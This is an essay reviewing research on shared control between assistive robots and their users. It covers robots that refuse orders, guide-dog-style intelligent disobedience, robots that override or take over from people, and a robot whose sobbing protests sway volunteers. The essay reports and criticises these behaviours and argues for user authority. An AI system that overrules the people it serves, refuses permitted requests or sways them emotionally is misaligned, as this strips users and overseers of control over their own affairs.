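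The strongest case for accepting that loss is in Inagaki (2018), *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"). In his example, a tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly in front of you, and you are too close to stop in time. You swerve towards the next lane, where another car is approaching from behind. Hard protection detects that car and holds you in your lane. Confused, you turn the wheel further but still hit the tanker. The software detected the approaching car correctly, but keeping you in your lane was the wrong response because hitting that car would have been less dangerous than hitting the tanker. With soft protection, you could have forced the wheel round.

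Inagaki uses the difference between a slip and a mistake to decide when hard protection is acceptable. In a slip, a person does something they didn't intend. In a mistake, they do what they intended, but the intention rests on a false belief. A driver who changes lanes in front of a faster car may be making a mistake, but may also have judged the car to be far enough away, or be avoiding an obstacle ahead. Software cannot reliably tell which. A driver who stamps on the accelerator in a car park has almost certainly meant to brake, so Inagaki thinks that a system that recognises the car park from camera images may block the acceleration completely. This inference could still be wrong, since a driver may need to leave a car park in a hurry, but it is much safer than an inference about the lane change, and the block serves what the driver was trying to do.

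This also seems a good test for assistive robots. If a muscle spasm throws the joystick to its limit, the user did not intend the movement, so the software can block it without overruling them. If the user steers the gripper slowly towards their own cheek, they probably intend the movement. The software would have to learn each user's ordinary movements, because one person's normal steering may resemble another person's spasm.

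A system can also use both kinds of protection, at the risk of confusing people. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, tested such a system with 42 drivers in a simulator over a month. When part of another car was visible at the edge of the windscreen, the system gave a warning and stiffened the wheel. When the other car was hidden in the blind spot, the system disconnected the driver's steering and moved the driver's car away. This division is sensible because a driver who cannot see a car is unlikely to have a good reason for steering into it.

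Collisions fell significantly as soon as the drivers had the system. Their trust in it, understanding of it and driving improved later, with experience and training. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, many collisions occurred when drivers misunderstood the different degrees of intervention and steered against the system. A month of staged hazards provides far more practice than ordinary driving, in which emergencies are rare. The user of a robot arm, who might feel its corrections at every meal, could more easily learn how it behaves.

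In 2011 Inagaki reported that emergency braking systems in Japan were designed to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it, because the authorities feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car could always save them. Inagaki doubted this. Cruise control gives its user time to relax, but emergency braking acts for only a few seconds and saves the driver no effort beforehand. The driver also couldn't step in if it failed, so relying on it would mean risking one's life for no benefit. This argument is fairly convincing for emergencies, but it doesn't apply to a robot arm that corrects every reach, because its user can save effort by steering carelessly.

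### Refusing an order

A robot that takes spoken orders can object before anything moves. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do it now.
4. **Social role:** the person giving the order has a role that obliges the robot to obey.
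5. **Permissibility:** carrying out the order would not violate a rule about what is acceptable.

A robot that lacks the knowledge, capacity or time to carry out an order cannot obey it. Only role and permissibility give it a reason to refuse an order it could carry out. Briggs and Scheutz express this as a logical rule in which a robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to do so and is not permitted to refrain. A supervisor's order creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator may set. The robot is permitted to refrain if the action is unsafe, which they define as possibly harming anyone, including the robot.

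*Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, a 2017 Scientific American article by Briggs and Scheutz, uses examples to show why the conditions are needed. A care robot takes an elderly woman to the park, where she dozes off on a bench. A passing prankster orders the robot to fetch him a pizza, and it goes, leaving her alone. Checking the prankster's role would have prevented this. In another example, a distracted cook tells a robot to pour the olive oil, thinking it has reached the salad, but it is still by a hot stove. The cook is entitled to give orders, so only checking whether the action is permissible would prevent an accident.

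Briggs and Scheutz tried their rules on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall, standing on a table. It sat and stood on command. When its operator told it to walk forward at the edge of the table, it refused and explained that there was no support ahead. The operator repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The operator then promised to catch it. The robot accepted the promise as an exception to its rule, and when told again to walk, it stepped off the edge into the operator's hands.

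The refusal here works rather like soft protection, except that the person overrides it by giving a reason instead of using physical force. In *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, Ackerman points out that the robot's explanation matters because the person learns from it what information would satisfy the failed condition. In another of the team's demonstrations, the robot refuses to walk into a wall that its operator knows is not solid. But the robot cannot check what people tell it, and Briggs and Scheutz admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into a bad fall.

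A more basic problem with the safety rule is that it doesn't account for how likely the harm is or how bad it would be, both of which the break-even condition requires. Read literally, "possibly harming anyone" covers pouring tea, because tea can scald. In practice the robot applied the rule only to hazards that its programmers had described, so it treated any other danger as safe. Briggs and Scheutz presented their system as a proof of concept, and it shows that a robot can give a relevant reason for refusing, but not that it would refuse at the right times.

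People may give way to a robot's objection even when its reason is bad. In another experiment that Briggs and Scheutz describe, volunteers had to order a robot to knock down towers made of cans, including a red one it had just finished building. When the robot obeyed without protest, every volunteer had the red tower knocked down. When it protested that it had worked hard on the tower, and eventually knelt and made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. No one was in danger, and the robot would have obeyed after three protests. A designer who enables a robot to object therefore also enables it to influence people, whether or not its objections are sound.

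### How far the guide dog is a guide

*The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) takes its model from guide dogs. A blind handler who wants to cross a road says "hop up" to tell a hesitating dog to move on. Trainers teach the dog to ignore this command when it perceives that obeying would be dangerous, such as when a car is coming. Trainers and researchers call this intelligent disobedience, which means refusing or overriding an order because obeying it would defeat one of the person's goals, such as staying safe.

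Mirsky and Stone challenge researchers to build a robot that can do the same. Only about 2 per cent of blind people work with a guide dog, and each dog costs more than $50,000 and takes up to two years to raise and train. Mirsky and Stone divide the robot's task into five steps.

1. **Global objectives:** understand standing aims, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. **Local objectives:** understand what the handler wants now, such as reaching a shop.
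3. **Plan recognition:** work out how the handler means to do it, such as by crossing here.
4. **Consistency check:** judge whether the order conflicts with the standing aims.
5. **Mediation:** decide what to do about a conflict, which may mean waiting, leading the handler to another crossing or refusing outright.

Intelligent disobedience requires a robot to reason about what its user is trying to do. Briggs and Scheutz's rules did not require this, since the Nao did not need to know why anyone wanted it to walk forward. Mirsky and Stone do not count a wheelchair that merely refuses to hit a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it does not reason about where its user is trying to go. A robot that does reason about the destination can offer another way of getting there, which is usually more helpful than a flat refusal, but it can also misunderstand where the user wants to go.

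The dog is a persuasive example, but it disobeys only in the kinds of situation its trainers have prepared it for. There is little doubt that it has the better information, because it can see the car and the handler cannot. Refusing usually means standing still on the pavement, where a false alarm delays the handler by a few seconds, so the break-even condition is easy to meet. The handler has also chosen to work with the dog and typically spends about two weeks training with it, which partly answers the charge of paternalism. A handler who is determined to cross can still let go of the harness.

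Some proposed robots share these features of the guide dog example, and others don't. A robot guide that stops at the kerb has nearly all of them, although Mirsky and Stone want it to use reasonable force to hold its handler back, which makes letting go harder. Their 2021 paper *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* also describes a wheelchair that slows or brakes while crossing a congested road, even when there is no immediate danger and its driver is still pressing forward. The driver can probably see the traffic as well as the wheelchair can, cannot step out of the chair and may be safer on the far side. The paper also describes a smart cane that directs its user away from a blocked route when nobody is in danger. This advice could be useful, but the user may know that the workmen let residents through. The guide dog example does little to justify overruling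 the wheelchair driver or the cane user.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, arranges disobedience on a scale that follows the levels of autonomy for cars.

| Level | What disobedience means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, though a fault may look like it | A factory arm stops because its motor fails |
| 1 | Offering help or corrections unasked | A program corrects a writer's grammar |
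| 2 | Ignoring an order | A guide dog will not cross the road |
| 3 | Taking control for a limited time | A guide dog pulls its handler round an obstacle |
| 4 | Breaking a limit on the machine's own conduct | A warehouse robot breaks through a fence to remove explosives from a fire |
| 5 | Rejecting the whole mission | A farm-management system changes what the farm is for |

The scale usefully separates refusing an order from taking over, but Mirsky does not apply it consistently. At level 1, the user is supposed to decide whether to accept a correction, yet one example is a grammar checker that changes a legal document after its user has dismissed the suggestion. At level 3, a surgical robot interrupts a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding, although the surgeon may be stitching because of the bleeding.

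Mirsky is more cautious about where to use the scale. Navigation suits disobedience because the destination is clear, the rules are fairly definite and sensors provide immediate feedback. Surgery, education and mental health have more complicated goals and slower feedback, so designers in those fields have reason to prefer compliance. Mirsky also warns that attackers might exploit a machine's ability to disobey by tricking it into overriding its own safeguards. The guide dog operates at levels 2 and 3, so its long success is good evidence for robots that refuse to cross a road but isn't evidence for robots that break through fences.

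### When disobedience helps an imperfect person

A robot may also have grounds to disobey when nobody is in danger, because people sometimes ask for the wrong thing. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a mathematical model. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. As in the off-switch game, the robot is trying to do what is best for the person without knowing their preferences, but here it can learn about those preferences from the orders.

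The person usually orders good actions but sometimes orders worse ones. More precisely, the chance of ordering an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the action's value to the person and β measures how erratic the person is. With β close to zero the person always orders the best action, and with a very large β they order at random. Milli and colleagues define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as

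Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action].

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's orders, so a robot must sometimes disobey to improve on them. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, which acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences given all the orders so far, never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. It does strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational, because the full history of orders gives more information about what the person wants than the latest order alone.

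Suppose the user of a robot arm always wants water but presses the button for juice one time in ten. An arm that always obeys brings the right drink 90 per cent of the time. An arm that has learnt the user's preference treats the occasional order for juice as a mistake and brings water every time.

Now suppose that the user wants juice two times in ten, to take with a pill, and still presses the wrong button one time in ten. The obedient arm is still right 90 per cent of the time. The arm that learns has no information about the pill. It receives orders for juice 26 per cent of the time, treats them all as errors and keeps bringing water, so it is right only 80 per cent of the time. Disobedience now makes the arm less accurate because its model leaves out something the user cares about.

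Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten possible actions, each described by ten features. With a correct model, the robot gained an advantage over time and became less obedient, until it followed only the best orders. It took longer to learn what erratic people wanted, but eventually had more to gain from helping them. When the model lacked some of the features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

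How a robot learns a person's preferences also affects how easily it goes wrong. A robot that adopts the preferences that make the person's orders most probable will choose the same actions even if it misjudges how erratic the person is. The same misjudgment can change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

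They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys all of the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one taken alone. If it can't explain too many of them, the robot stays obedient. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing from the model and did not worsen them when none were missing. It would not help the user with the pill, because an order for juice makes sense by itself as the order of somebody who likes juice. The arm would pass the check and go on bringing water. It could find out by asking "Did you mean juice?", but a robot in this setup can only obey or do something else.

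## The view that control should go to whoever will do better at that moment

A fixed rule about who wins a disagreement wastes one party's strengths. The user of a robot arm knows which cup they want, but the arm's software has to infer it. The arm can place its gripper within a few millimetres, which is hard to do with a joystick and harder with a tremor. Some engineers therefore want control to shift from moment to moment according to each party's skill and confidence and the likely consequences, with neither party having final authority as a matter of principle.

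Hagenow and colleagues describe several systems that work this way. In one, for manufacturing in confined spaces, the robot takes over when a learned model predicts with certainty that the robot will be faster than a person teleoperating it. Another gives control back to the person as the robot's vision gets worse. Demands on a person's attention also matter, because someone who looks after five robots may be a better driver than any of them but can steer only one at a time.

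Engineers apply this idea in two main ways. They blend the person's commands with the machine's and adjust the proportions, or they switch control from one to the other when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption.

### Blending two commands

The usual formula for blending is a weighted average:

output = *a* × robot's command + (1 − *a*) × user's command

The weight *a* ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose the user's push on the joystick would move the gripper forward at 10 cm per second but also left at 4 cm per second, while the robot's command would move it straight forward at 10 cm per second. With *a* at 0.5, the gripper drifts left at 2 cm per second, so the user can be twice as inaccurate and still reach the cup.

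As early as 1963, an engineer named Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many later methods of correcting rough commands fit the same blending formula. Software that constantly pushes the gripper away from obstacles is a blend with a fixed *a*. Software that takes over a grasp once the gripper is close to the object is a blend in which *a* jumps from 0 to 1, so even traded control can be written this way.

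The two commands can also cancel each other. If *a* is 0.5 and the user pushes left while the robot pushes right equally hard, the arm stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always escape such a deadlock by pushing some other way, unless the software exactly cancels every possible push, or takes full control and then does nothing. They don't prove that the arm, once moving, will go where the user wants.

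### Inferring the goal

Blending helps only if the robot's command leads to the right object, so the software first has to infer which object the user is after. The simplest method picks the one nearest to the gripper. A better method also takes into account where the movement began, because people rarely take long detours to the thing they want. In a simple form, the probability of each goal is proportional to

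P(goal) × exp(−detour),

where P(goal) is its probability before the user moved. The detour is the cost of the movement so far, plus the cheapest way of finishing it, minus the cheapest way of reaching the goal from the start.

Suppose cup A was 40 cm from the gripper at the start and cup B was 50 cm away. The user has now moved the gripper 20 cm, which leaves A 25 cm away and B 31 cm away. Reaching A by this route takes 45 cm in total, 5 cm longer than going straight there, while reaching B takes 51 cm, only 1 cm longer. If every 2 cm of detour counts as one unit of penalty, and the cups were equally likely at the start, the probability that the user wants B is now 88 per cent. The simplest method picks A, because it is nearer.

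The same calculation works for joysticks and other ways of steering an arm. It goes wrong when people don't move as the cost function assumes. Some of the people Dragan and Srinivasa tested moved one joint at a time, which looks like a detour whichever object they are reaching for. When one object is directly behind another, a small wobble makes the method favour the farther one.

### How confidence sets the blend

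Dragan and Srinivasa propose that *a* should depend on the level of confidence in the software's prediction. One simple measure is max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If *D* is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 for an object 30 cm away and 0.75 for one 10 cm away. The designer then has to decide how much help a given level of confidence justifies. A timid setting gives the software more control as confidence grows but never full control, whereas an aggressive setting gives it full control as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

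The researchers compared the two by asking eight students to make a robot arm grasp one of two objects on a table. The students steered the robot by moving their arms while a sensor tracked their bodies. In half the tasks, the researchers told the software which object was the right one. In the other half, the software began with the wrong object and switched only when the student's movement came closer to the right one.

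Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the software was wrong. Aggressive help was faster than timid help for every student when the task was hard and the software was right, but timid help was better when the software was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the software is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. This implies that a wrong takeover loses about five times as much time as a right one saves. The exact figure comes from eight students and two objects, so it is a poor guide to use in a home kitchen. But a wrong takeover will usually lose more time than a right one saves, because the user has to notice it and then struggle against the arm.

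Such struggles are also useful evidence of a person's goal. When the arm headed for the wrong object, the students quickly moved against it, which lowered the software's confidence and gave them back control. But aggressive help also made their goals harder to infer, because students moved less precisely when the robot was doing most of the work.

On easy tasks, some students preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the arm's movements during aggressive help without realising that they were no longer steering. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people prefer manual or autonomous control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the disagreement to differences in task difficulty, since people welcomed more help on hard tasks. In the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they conclude that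 the blend should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that predicts one goal before helping can do little while several goals are likely. But if two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, a robot arm can usefully move toward them before it is clear which one the user wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), by Shervin Javdani and colleagues, treats the user's goal as unknown and chooses the movement expected to work best on average across all the possible goals.

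Suppose a robot arm that heads straight for cup A takes 4 seconds if the user wants A, but 7 seconds if the user wants B, because it has to turn back. Heading between the cups takes 4.5 seconds in either case. If the user is equally likely to want either cup, heading for A takes 5.5 seconds on average, so the arm should head between them. It should commit to A only when the probability that the user wants A exceeds 83 per cent, but it still helps before then by moving towards both cups.

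An exact solution would take too much computation, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the goal will become clear after the next step. This is reasonable when the user's steering soon reveals the goal. But it also means the arm never acts just to find out what the user wants, for example by pausing where the paths to the two cups divide.

### When the average is worse than either plan

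The best-known failure of blending happens when the person and the software try to pass an obstacle on opposite sides. If a wheelchair user steers to the left of a post and the software plans to go right, the average of the two paths goes straight into it. Trautman (2015) makes the general point in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that an average of two safe paths can be unsafe.

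Adjusting the proportions does not help much. Suppose the middle of the chair must pass at least 40 cm from the middle of the post, and the user aims 50 cm to the left and the software 50 cm to the right. The chair hits the post for every value of *a* between 0.1 and 0.9, so the blend is safe only when one party has nearly all the control. A weight that rises smoothly with confidence can pass through this whole range as the chair approaches the post.

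Trautman traces the problem to what the formula leaves out. He starts from a model that considers many possible paths for the user, the robot and any people nearby, and chooses the most probable combination. The weighted average follows from this model if the software takes the user's latest push literally and keeps only one plan of its own. In that case

*a* = γ / (γ + σ),

where γ measures how far the robot may depart from the user's wishes and σ how uncertain its own plan is. With only one plan, the software cannot change sides. If it also kept the left-hand route as a second choice, it could see that this route was safe and suited the user.

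For example, suppose the software scores the left-hand route 0.4 for safety and efficiency, the right-hand route 0.6, and the route through the post zero. It scores the same routes 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 for agreement with the user's steering. Multiplying each route's two scores gives 0.36 for left, 0.06 for right and zero for the post, so the chair goes left. Trautman also proves that linear blending is in general worse than the best possible choice on a combined measure of agreement, safety and efficiency. This proof is less persuasive than the example of the post, because his own method is designed to optimise that measure.

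A simpler remedy is to check the blended path before following it. *HI-DWA* (2022), a paper on robots that let a person move around a distant building, points out that most path-blending methods don't properly check for collisions. Another option is to leave the user in full control until the software detects a hazard and takes over. This avoids the post but gives the user no help with steering the rest of the time. Despite these objections, the weighted average is still the usual starting point, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025).

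### Reading intent from the eyes

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers what an operator wants from the joystick and an eye tracker on the monitor. People tend to look at an object before they reach for it, so gaze can reveal the goal early. At each moment the software multiplies the previous probability that each object is the goal by how well the joystick movement fits that object and by how well the gaze fits it.

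The blend depends on how spread out these probabilities are. The software measures the spread by their entropy, scaled to run from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all objects equally likely), and the robot's weight is 1 minus this number. With six objects, the weight starts at zero. If one object reaches 50 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, the weight is only 16 per cent. If one object reaches 90 per cent and the others have 2 per cent each, it rises to 73 per cent.

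The software then plans a few steps ahead and treats a minimum distance from obstacles as a strict limit, so averaging will not steer the robot into a post. It can still steer the gripper between objects, though. If two objects are equally likely and the software has ruled out the rest, the robot has 61 per cent of the weight and pulls the gripper towards the point midway between them. This is harmless early in the movement, and the operator's next glance will often show which object they want, but it would be a nuisance if it continued close to the objects.

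Twenty people with an average age of 22 used the system to take items out of a plastic crate. They needed 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier methods that set the amount of help by distance. The robot's share of control averaged 68 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the faster of the earlier methods, yet people's ratings of how much control they felt they had did not differ significantly between the system and that method. So people do not necessarily notice losing control when the robot is going where they want it to go.

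These are large improvements over the earlier methods, but the experiment did not test plain manual control. The participants had also practised on the same task. Genua and colleagues have not yet compared the system with a version that ignores gaze, so it is unclear how much the eye tracker contributes.

### Switching control

Blending requires the person to keep steering, which is tiring and leaves no time for anything else. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) therefore studies traded control. Its method, Flip-Team, calculates when the benefits of switching control outweigh the drawbacks.

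The person and the robot share the aim of minimising a total cost, which includes poor performance and the burden of each switch, such as the mental effort of taking over or the risk of a bad transition. The rules favour the person, because control passes from the person to the robot only if both agree. When the robot has control, the person may try to override it, but the attempt takes effect only with probability *p*, which is high for an alert operator and low for a tired or overly trusting one. Chiou and colleagues' search robot could take control from its operator without agreement, which these rules would not allow.

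Suppose the robot has control, and the task's cost from the next step onwards will be 10 if the robot keeps control and 6 if the person takes over. Human control would therefore reduce this cost by 4. Switching has a cost of 2 for the person and 1 for the robot, and the person incurs theirs even if an override fails.

| Choice | How to calculate the total | Total if *p* = 0.9 | Total if *p* = 0.5 |
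|---|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps control | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The person overrides alone | 2 + 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*) | 8.4 | 10 |
| Both agree to a handover | 2 + 1 + 6 | 9 | 9 |

If *p* is 0.9, the person should override the robot, because the attempt will probably succeed and avoids the robot's switching penalty. If *p* is 0.5, overriding is on average no better than leaving the robot in control, and an agreed handover is best. With these penalties, the best choice changes from a handover to an override at a *p* of 0.75.

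Banik and Hovakimyan also derive a more general threshold, *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *h* is the person's switching cost and *r* is the robot's. When *p* is below this threshold, an override is never the best choice, however much human control would save. Here the threshold is two thirds.

Comparing the totals is safer than using the theorem's decision rule, because the rule does not compare an agreed handover with leaving the robot in control. If human control saved only 2.5 and *p* were 0.5, the rule would recommend a handover even though the two switching costs add up to 3.

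Designers should therefore have the robot issue a takeover request, even if preparing the handover takes some effort, rather than rely on an inattentive operator to step in unprompted. Banik and Hovakimyan similarly suggest alerting the person, or making it easier to switch, when *p* is low.

However, their model assumes that an agreed handover always succeeds. People who have stopped paying attention may not respond well to a request either, because vigilance declines during long monitoring. If both parties incurred their switching costs whether or not the handover worked, it would have to work more than 75 per cent of the time in this example to be better than doing nothing.

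Measuring *p* is also difficult. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it from how often a person has overridden the robot when it had control and had not asked for a handover. But a person who rarely intervenes may be inattentive, or may be watching closely and see no reason to interfere. If a robot performed well for a week, even its most careful supervisor would seem negligent by this measure. A better estimate would count only the occasions when someone should have intervened, but these are rare and hard to identify.

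### The quadrotor test

Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated four-rotor drone descending to a target height. The "human" was a second program that reached the target faster but used more control effort. The researchers set *p* by hand at 0.3 for the start of the descent, 0.7 for the middle and 0.4 for the end.

| Strategy | Average total cost | Switches | Time under "human" control |
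|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always the "human" | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always the robot | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Switch when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's total was 6 per cent lower than that of the "human" alone and 11 per cent lower than that of the robot alone. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35 and 47 per cent, which do not match these totals.

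The most instructive result came from the last strategy, which gave control to the "human" whenever the drone was too far from its target state and took it back afterwards. This strategy did worse than leaving either party in charge throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Flip-Team switched about twice as often. The timing of the switches, or the losses from failed override attempts, probably mattered more than the number of switches.

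The test shows that the calculation can find a good schedule when the costs and *p* are known. It provides no evidence about people, because nobody has calibrated *p* on real operators. The flight also lasted only three seconds, barely enough time for a real operator to notice that control had switched.

### The state of the field

Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues examined, 32 used blending and 12 used traded control. The largest group, with 41 papers, used optimisation, which can account for obstacles and comfort as well as the user's command. Arbitration rules are hard to compare because there are no generally accepted benchmarks and tasks and measures vary so much.

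Generative AI may remove one of the older limits, because recent models can learn several ways of doing the same task, such as passing a post on either side. Some researchers use these models to turn a user's rough command into a similar movement that is plausible given what the model has learnt. But Hagenow and colleagues say that robots running on these models are still brittle in unfamiliar settings, and that researchers have yet to work out how best to represent the models' uncertainty. This is a serious problem if confidence decides who has control, because a robot that is wrongly confident will take over when it should not.

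### Better at what?

A more basic objection is that nobody can judge who will do better without an agreed goal and an agreed measure. Both are fairly clear for a drone descending to a set height, but they were not in Chiou and colleagues' experiment, because the software measured progress along a route while the operator had stopped to read a sign. Flip-Team avoids this problem by assuming that both parties minimise the same cost function.

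The measure can also change what people want. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that is very good at making coffee and terrible at making tea. Its user might settle for coffee more and more often, and a system that measured speed or the number of tasks completed would record this as a success. Most experiments in the field last less than an hour, so they could not detect such a change.

Defenders of this view can reply that the measure should include everything the user cares about. If a user likes to pour their own tea, the designer can count taking control away from them as a disadvantage, so that the robot takes over only when the benefit is large enough. This works in principle, but someone has to decide how much weight to give that disadvantage, and the right weight will differ between users and perhaps from day to day. *Toward Seamless Transitions Between Shared Control and Supervised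 Autonomy in Robotic Assistance* (Bustamante, Quere and colleagues, 2021) reports that many people who use assistive robots prefer to have control even when it means more work. On the wheelchair-mounted arm it describes, only the user can start or stop autonomous operation.

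## The view that the person using the robot should set the terms

The fourth view is that the person the robot is helping should decide how much keeping control matters compared with speed and accuracy. A designer who weighs these against each other makes that decision for them. Under this view, the user decides how much the robot does, when it may act without being asked and when it may refuse, and can choose slower or clumsier help without having to justify the choice. This is narrower than the view that a human should always make the final decision, because it requires that human to be the user. A care worker or an engineer who overrules the user takes the decision away from the person whose meal or journey it is, just as a robot can.

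### Dignity and paternalism

The case for this view starts from dignity, a person's standing as someone whose decisions about their own life others must respect. People who eat, dress or move with a robot's help still direct their own lives. A robot that doesn't follow their directions can wrong them even if the food reaches their mouth and nobody gets hurt.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes why feeding himself mattered to Tyler Schrenk, who had quadriplegia and helped to design the robot. For a long time he would go without food rather than let anyone but his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge".

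Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, define paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy against their will to serve their best interests. It is ableist when its only justification is that the person is disabled. Robot-mediated paternalism happens when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit its user, and the user either doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. They say "mediated" because the decisions that need judging are those of the people who designed the robot to behave that way.

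Under this definition, automation isn't always paternalistic. When a user reaches for the sugar bowl, a robot arm that straightens the path is helping with the user's own aim, even if it does most of the steering. It becomes paternalistic if it nudges the gripper towards the fruit instead, however slightly. The way a robot helps can also be paternalistic. A user who wants to eat better may still object to a robot that records every lapse.

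The main example in the paper is María, who has recently had a stroke and has trouble with her memory, vision and balance. Her son, who lives hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it. Ghosh and colleagues think that imposing the robot would be paternalistic, and so would each alert it sent without her consent. They want mother and son to decide together, but leave open what should happen if they cannot agree. On the view that the user sets the terms, the decision is María's as long as she understands the risk of another stroke, though her son may keep trying to persuade her.

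A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes a similar scenario, in which sensors tell your family that you have been in the bathroom too long and a digital assistant tells you to put your wine back in the fridge. It then asks whether your reaction would change if the person being monitored were eighty. This suggests a useful test for designers, who could ask whether they would accept the same interference with a non-disabled forty-year-old who faced the same risk. The test still allows some special precautions, because the risks can differ. For example, a fall is more dangerous for someone who cannot get up afterwards.

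### Independence that other people help to make

Many philosophers of care defend relational autonomy, the idea that the people, institutions and devices around someone partly make their independence possible. They reject the view, which the argument so far may suggest, that a person is autonomous only when left alone. A wheelchair user who decides to visit a friend depends on a charged battery, a ramp and perhaps a carer who helps with a coat, and would be less independent without them.

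Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) used this idea to study a feeding robot in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. Nine patients with severe mobility problems each ate a snack with it on five days. Three patients started each spoonful with a button, three with their gaze and by opening their mouths, and three had a version that also talked to them. Which version they used made no noticeable difference to how the meals went.

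Still, the patients said that the robot improved their autonomy and well-being, even though they had little say. They ate whichever dairy dessert the spoon could hold, and one man who asked for custard got fat-free yogurt. Engineers spent about twenty minutes a day setting up the arm, sometimes with seven or more people in the room. Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute the patients' approval to the attention that came with the robot, including visits from grandchildren who did not usually come. They acknowledge that people often respond well to being part of a study.

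I think this stretches the word "autonomy" too far. The patients had good reason to enjoy the company, but somebody who is well looked after may still be unable to choose their own dessert. Relational autonomy is more convincing as an account of what a person needs to have a choice. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, likewise object that the ethics of care robots concentrates on the individual user and the robot, and so misses much of what matters. The user of a feeding robot can set the terms only if someone has time to mount the arm and cut up the food.

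### A dial for the robot's share of control

Collier and colleagues studied what terms users set by giving 24 people a joystick and a seven-joint robot arm that blended their steering with its own. The arm always had the correct target and headed straight for it, so it never steered towards the wrong object. It moved only while the person was using the joystick, even when it had full control of the direction.

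In the first part of the experiment, the researchers set the robot's share themselves and didn't tell participants what it was. After some of the grasps, participants rated statements, including one that the arm had moved "as if it was obeying my will". As the robot's share rose, the arm's paths became shorter and participants' sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling what happens, fell. Across all the ratings, a stronger sense of agency was associated with a longer path (correlation 0.52).

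That correlation is moderate and does not mean that every gain in performance reduces agency. Some grasps in which the robot had a large share of control followed a nearly ideal path and still got agency ratings above neutral. The 120 ratings also came from only 24 people, so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent ones would be.

Collier and colleagues suggest that agency falls when the arm visibly departs from the user's command, and they measure the departure by the angle between that command and the arm's movement. Suppose the user pushes straight ahead and the robot's command is 40 degrees to the right, at the same speed. The arm moves 20 degrees away from the user's command if the two have equal shares of control, and about 30 degrees away if the robot's share is 75 per cent. If the two commands point the same way, the angle is zero whatever the robot's share. This may be why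 the operators in Genua and colleagues' experiment did not report feeling less control when the robot took a much larger share.

In the second part, participants could turn a dial at any time to change the robot's share of control. Each tried eight times to grasp either a thin bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter.

| What participants did with the dial | Share of the 192 attempts |
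|---|---|
| Average setting at or near half | 53.6% |
| Average setting around full robot control | 20.3% |
| Dial at zero, with no help | 4.7% |
| Never changed the setting during the attempt | 66.7% |
| Changed it by enough to notice | 15.6% |

The dial started at half every time, and many participants may have left it there, so the results don't show that most people want to share control equally. Collier and colleagues acknowledge this, and also think that turning a dial while steering an arm may have been too much work. Participants chose full robot control about four times as often as no robot control, which shows that people don't always choose the setting that gives them the most agency. A designer who gives users a dial still has a lot of influence through its starting position.

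### Who stands behind the robot

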